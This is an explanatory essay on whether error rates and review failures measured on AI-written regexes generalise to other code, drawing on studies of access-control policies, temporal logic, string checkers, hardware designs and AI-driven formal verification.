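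In the conversations they studied later, from April 2023 to May 2024, users had not asked for a review, and no model ever commented that a regex was open to ReDoS, whether the user or the model had written it. About three quarters of the coding conversations used versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest used early versions of GPT-4. These conversations don't show how often the models would have detected ReDoS if asked, but a user who didn't know about it wouldn't have learned of it from the model.

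*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a newer example, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex found a ReDoS vulnerability in ua-parser-js. This JavaScript library identifies a visitor's browser and device and has about 46.5 million downloads a week. Codex searched the source code and traced how text from a visitor's request reaches a regex that can backtrack heavily. It then checked whether the program limits the length of that text, ran a test input, found that matching was slow and reported the problem.

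Besides judging the regex, Codex established that an attacker controls the input and that the regex is slow on a real engine, the other two conditions for an attack that Bhuiyan and colleagues list. Neither a detector that examines only the regex nor a chatbot that can't run code could establish both. But the paper presents this as a single motivating example. It doesn't show how many vulnerable regexes the agent would miss in other programs, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

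## Whether the results carry over to other AI-written code

Regexes are a tiny part of the code that models write. Results on regexes apply to the rest only if four premises hold:

1. Regexes are real code, which developers request and use.
2. Models write regexes much as they write other code, so error rates on the two rise and fall together.
3. Errors in regexes resemble errors in other code, so they pass tests for similar reasons.
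4. Reviewers read regexes much as they read other code, so they overlook similar mistakes.

The first premise is true, since regexes are common in working programs. The other three are less certain.

### How regexes differ from other code

A regex is short, keeps no state between calls and can't change files or other data. A model can write one without keeping track of what happened earlier in a program or how a distant module works. Error rates on regexes therefore don't reflect many of the difficulties of writing larger programs.

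Notation also affects the error rate, even for the same model and tasks. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 specifications of 433 small controllers and asked for each controller in two formats. It got 229 right in one format and 150 in the other. An error rate for regexes is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for Python. But the tendency to make more errors on more complex tasks does seem to carry over. Models made more mistakes on regexes with more deeply nested stars, and Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FSM*, found that accuracy on hardware designs fell sharply as the designs became more complex.

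The third premise holds for only some kinds of error. Apart from slow matching, a wrong regex can only match too much, too little or both. Other code can go wrong in many more ways. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to write proofs about CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They found that bugs go unnoticed in unusual cases, such as an error halfway through an update or an object that changes a dictionary during a search, neither of which has an equivalent in regexes.

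Wrong regexes resemble logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. A date regex that swaps day and month doesn't crash either. Regexes may therefore be a fair model for mistakes in code that checks or filters input, but not for crashes or timing errors.

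The fourth premise could fail in either direction. Regex notation is unusually hard to read because it lacks the descriptive names and layout that help a reviewer follow ordinary code. Someone who misses an error in a date regex might spot it in 20 lines of Python that check the same dates. But a reviewer can see a whole regex at once, which is impossible with a large program.

### Access-control policies

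Prasad and colleagues found that people who only read candidate regexes chose correctly 40 per cent of the time. They then repeated the study with access-control policies, which determine who may do what in a computer system.

One of their three policies covers a gradebook. It sets out when faculty, students and teaching assistants may view or grade an assignment, depending partly on whether the student has submitted it. The policy permits or refuses each request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment, just as a regex accepts or rejects each string. A reader can easily forget that the same person may be both a teaching assistant and a student.

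A language model wrote a policy for each problem, and the researchers reviewed it and used it as the correct answer. They then edited it to make three wrong candidates. One permitted too much, one too little, and one did some of both. As before, each group had 50 participants.

| Policy | Control group | PICK, policies shown | PICK, policies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
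| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Average | 44% | 65% | 67% |

The control group did about as badly as it had with regexes. Policies are built from ordinary words such as Faculty and Grade, so cryptic symbols can't be the only reason people choose wrongly. This result is the best evidence for the fourth premise, although the problems differed and the two averages are only roughly comparable.

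Accuracy was higher with PICK on all three policies, but the evidence is weaker than it was for regexes. Both PICK groups did significantly better on the accounting policy. Only the group that saw the policies did significantly better on the gradebook policy, and neither group did on the servers and firewalls policy.

PICK also seemed to change how people failed. Few participants in the control group rejected every candidate, so most of their failures came from choosing a wrong policy. Participants in each PICK group were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate. An administrator who has no policy knows to try again, but one who picks a slightly wrong policy may not find out for a long time. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and offer it only as something to investigate.

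The study doesn't show how often models write wrong policies, because the researchers introduced all the errors themselves. Every problem also had a right answer among its candidates, so the study didn't test whether people notice when all of them are wrong. Real policies can cover hundreds of roles, and reading those would probably be even less reliable.

### Temporal logic

The third language was linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to specify how software, robots and circuits must behave over time. The study used an instrument panel with coloured lights. One requirement was that whenever the red light is on, the blue light must be on then or later. The right formula is `G(r -> F(b))`, where `G` means "at every moment" and `F` means "now or later".

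One of the wrong candidates was `r -> F(b)`. Without the `G`, the formula applies only at the first moment. It is therefore satisfied if the red light is off at first and comes on later, even if the blue light never comes on. This small omission has a large effect, as did the missing parentheses in GPT-5's longer date regex.

Prasad and colleagues took candidate formulas from two earlier studies, in which people trained in LTL had written formulas for the same three requirements. They had 50 people with no assumed knowledge of LTL use PICK to judge example sequences of lights, without seeing the formulas. The novices reached the correct formula in 56 per cent of 150 attempts. The trained people had written a correct formula in 43 per cent of 240 attempts in one study and 44 per cent of 134 in the other. The novices did significantly better on only one of the three requirements.

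The novices had the easier task, because they chose from a list that always included a right answer, while the trained people had to write their own. No group only read the formulas, so the study can't show whether reviewers of LTL fail the way reviewers of regexes do. It does show that trained people often write a wrong formula for a one-sentence requirement.

Judging examples can also take some effort. Participants who found the right formula typically judged eight sequences when there were three candidates, and 14 to 16 when there were seven or nine.

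All three languages describe sets of acceptable strings, requests or sequences of events, and a program can compare two such sets. Prasad and colleagues explain why SQL, the standard database query language, doesn't fit this approach. No program can always decide whether one query's results include another's, and people struggle to judge a query's output because they have to check it against the tables in the database. Most programming languages have at least the first problem.

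### String requirements scored by tests and by proof

*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) compares testing with proof, which none of Prasad and colleagues' studies does. It uses requirements such as "an email address must contain exactly one @", covering 12 kinds of string, including passwords, dates and file paths. Four models turned each requirement into a checker, a piece of code that accepts or rejects a string.

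The models wrote each checker both as a Python function and as a logical formula for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true together. The researchers ran every checker on ten strings per requirement, five that satisfied it and five that didn't. For the logical versions, they also used a solver to try to prove that the checker was equivalent to a correct formula they had written by hand.

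With one requirement per prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote logical checkers that passed all ten tests more than 75 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so less than 20 per cent of the time. For every model, the gap between the share of checkers that passed the tests and the share that the solver proved correct almost disappeared. The true gap may be even smaller, because a checker counted as unproved if the solver ran out of time.

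One likely reason is that each requirement is a single condition. For instance, a checker that only looks for an @ fails as soon as a test string has two. A date regex combines conditions on the day, the month and their order, and tests can miss mistakes in how these interact. Ten tests for one condition are far more thorough than 25 for a whole format. If this explanation is right, the subtle-bug rate depends less on the language than on how much behaviour each test must cover, so a high rate for regexes wouldn't carry over to simple, well-tested functions.

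The Python results look even better, but they are only an upper limit on how many checkers were right, because Chen and colleagues knew of no method for proving two Python functions equivalent. Three of the models passed every test for every requirement, and Llama passed at least 98 per cent. The study had no reviewers.

### Hardware designs

Chip designers already use equivalence checking to confirm that a circuit behaves like the design it came from, so hardware might seem an obvious place to repeat the regex measurements.

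Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 hardware controllers with 4 to 59 states. For each one, a program generates a random state machine, and a language model invents a realistic purpose for it, such as reading data from a memory chip. A tool then translates the machine into a reference design, which averages 319 lines of code. A model also writes an English description, which averages 818 words. These tasks are therefore far larger than a typical request for a regex.

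The equivalence check tests the English descriptions. A model rebuilds the state machine from each one, and a solver compares the result with the original. If they differ, the researchers discard the task. This removes many descriptions that leave out something important, a problem in several of the regex datasets. It may not remove every ambiguous description, because the model could guess the intended meaning.

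Wu and colleagues instead used simulation to score the designs that models wrote for these tasks. A test program takes each design through every transition of the reference machine at least once, adds some random inputs and compares the outputs. This is much better coverage than most regexes get, but a wrong design could still pass if, for example, it moved to the wrong state and the test ended before that state produced a different output. The benchmark has the reference designs needed for an exact comparison, but the study doesn't report how many wrong designs passed the simulation. People reviewed a sample of the English descriptions, not the models' designs.

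### Programs written from formal specifications

Egolf and colleagues compared GPT-5 with specialised tools that search systematically for a correct program. They used a program to check every answer against a formal specification. GPT-5 had one attempt at each task, at medium reasoning effort.

| Task | Number | Specialised tool | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers specified in LTL | 433 | 396 | 229 |
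| Short functions | 148 | 137 | 143 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 |

The results for controllers use the format in which GPT-5 did better. Of its 204 failures there, 72 were cases where it gave no answer within its token limit, and 51 were answers with syntax errors. The checker proved another 40 answers wrong and ran out of time on the remaining 41. A single error rate would hide the distinction that also matters for regexes, between answers that fail at once and answers that run but are wrong. In the protocol tasks, 33 of GPT-5's 35 failures were answers that ran but were wrong.

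Like Hahn and Han's formal editing instructions, these tasks leave out mistakes in understanding a request, because they start from a formal specification. Egolf and colleagues had no reviewers and didn't run weaker tests to see which wrong answers would pass.

Their method for the recursive functions offers a little evidence that a good automatic search for failures can work almost as well as proof, at least on small functions. Proof can't be fully automated for every such function, so they used a program that searches for inputs on which a function breaks its specification. In earlier work, researchers had proved by hand that every function from the specialised tool that survived this search was correct. But those functions didn't come from a language model, whose mistakes might be harder to find.

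### Measuring errors in ordinary software directly

Researchers may not need a special testbed if a program can prove ordinary software correct. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. It doesn't matter how many mistakes a model makes while writing a proof, because a small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects invalid steps.

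Recent work makes formal verification much more realistic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure.

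During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. So in ordinary software too, passing even heavy testing does not prove that code is correct. However, some of these bugs had gone unnoticed for years, so people probably wrote much of the faulty code.

Such proofs can also provide a known total of errors, which is what makes regexes attractive as a testbed. If a repaired library is proved unable to crash, the repairs must have removed every error that could crash the original. A researcher could then work out what share of those errors a reviewer had found. The total covers only what the proof covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes this as 239 chosen entry points into the libraries, in a simplified model of a processor and of Linux.

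A failed proof is harder to interpret than a finished equivalence check on classical regexes, which establishes whether two regexes match the same strings. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages designed for this purpose. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The remaining 18 to 73 per cent isn't an error rate, because it may include correct programs that the models couldn't prove correct.

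This disadvantage is shrinking as models improve. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate for verification alone in Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent within a year, and those figures are more than a year old.

### A proof is only as good as its specification

A more lasting objection is that a proof covers only what the specification states, so a library proved never to crash can still return wrong answers. For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved. The proofs for the 123 libraries total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody could read that much, so confidence in the proofs depends on the proof checker, the specification and the model of the machine.

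Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but researchers in other fields agree. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) warns that a design can pass every available check without doing everything its designers intended.

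A reference regex can be wrong too, but it specifies whether each string should match, while a rule against crashes leaves most of a program's behaviour unspecified. Some ordinary software has a complete specification. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard. Keles points out that such specifications are much harder to write for software close to its users, such as a screen layout, than for a database.

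If models prove their own code correct, people will have less reason to review the code but will still need to review the specification. LTL formulas are such specifications, and the trained people in the two earlier studies got more than half of theirs wrong. The studies of PICK may therefore be more relevant to checking specifications than to reviewing programs. A regex used to validate input is also a short specification of what to accept, so a reviewer who approves a wrong one makes the same sort of mistake as an engineer who approves `r -> F(b)`.
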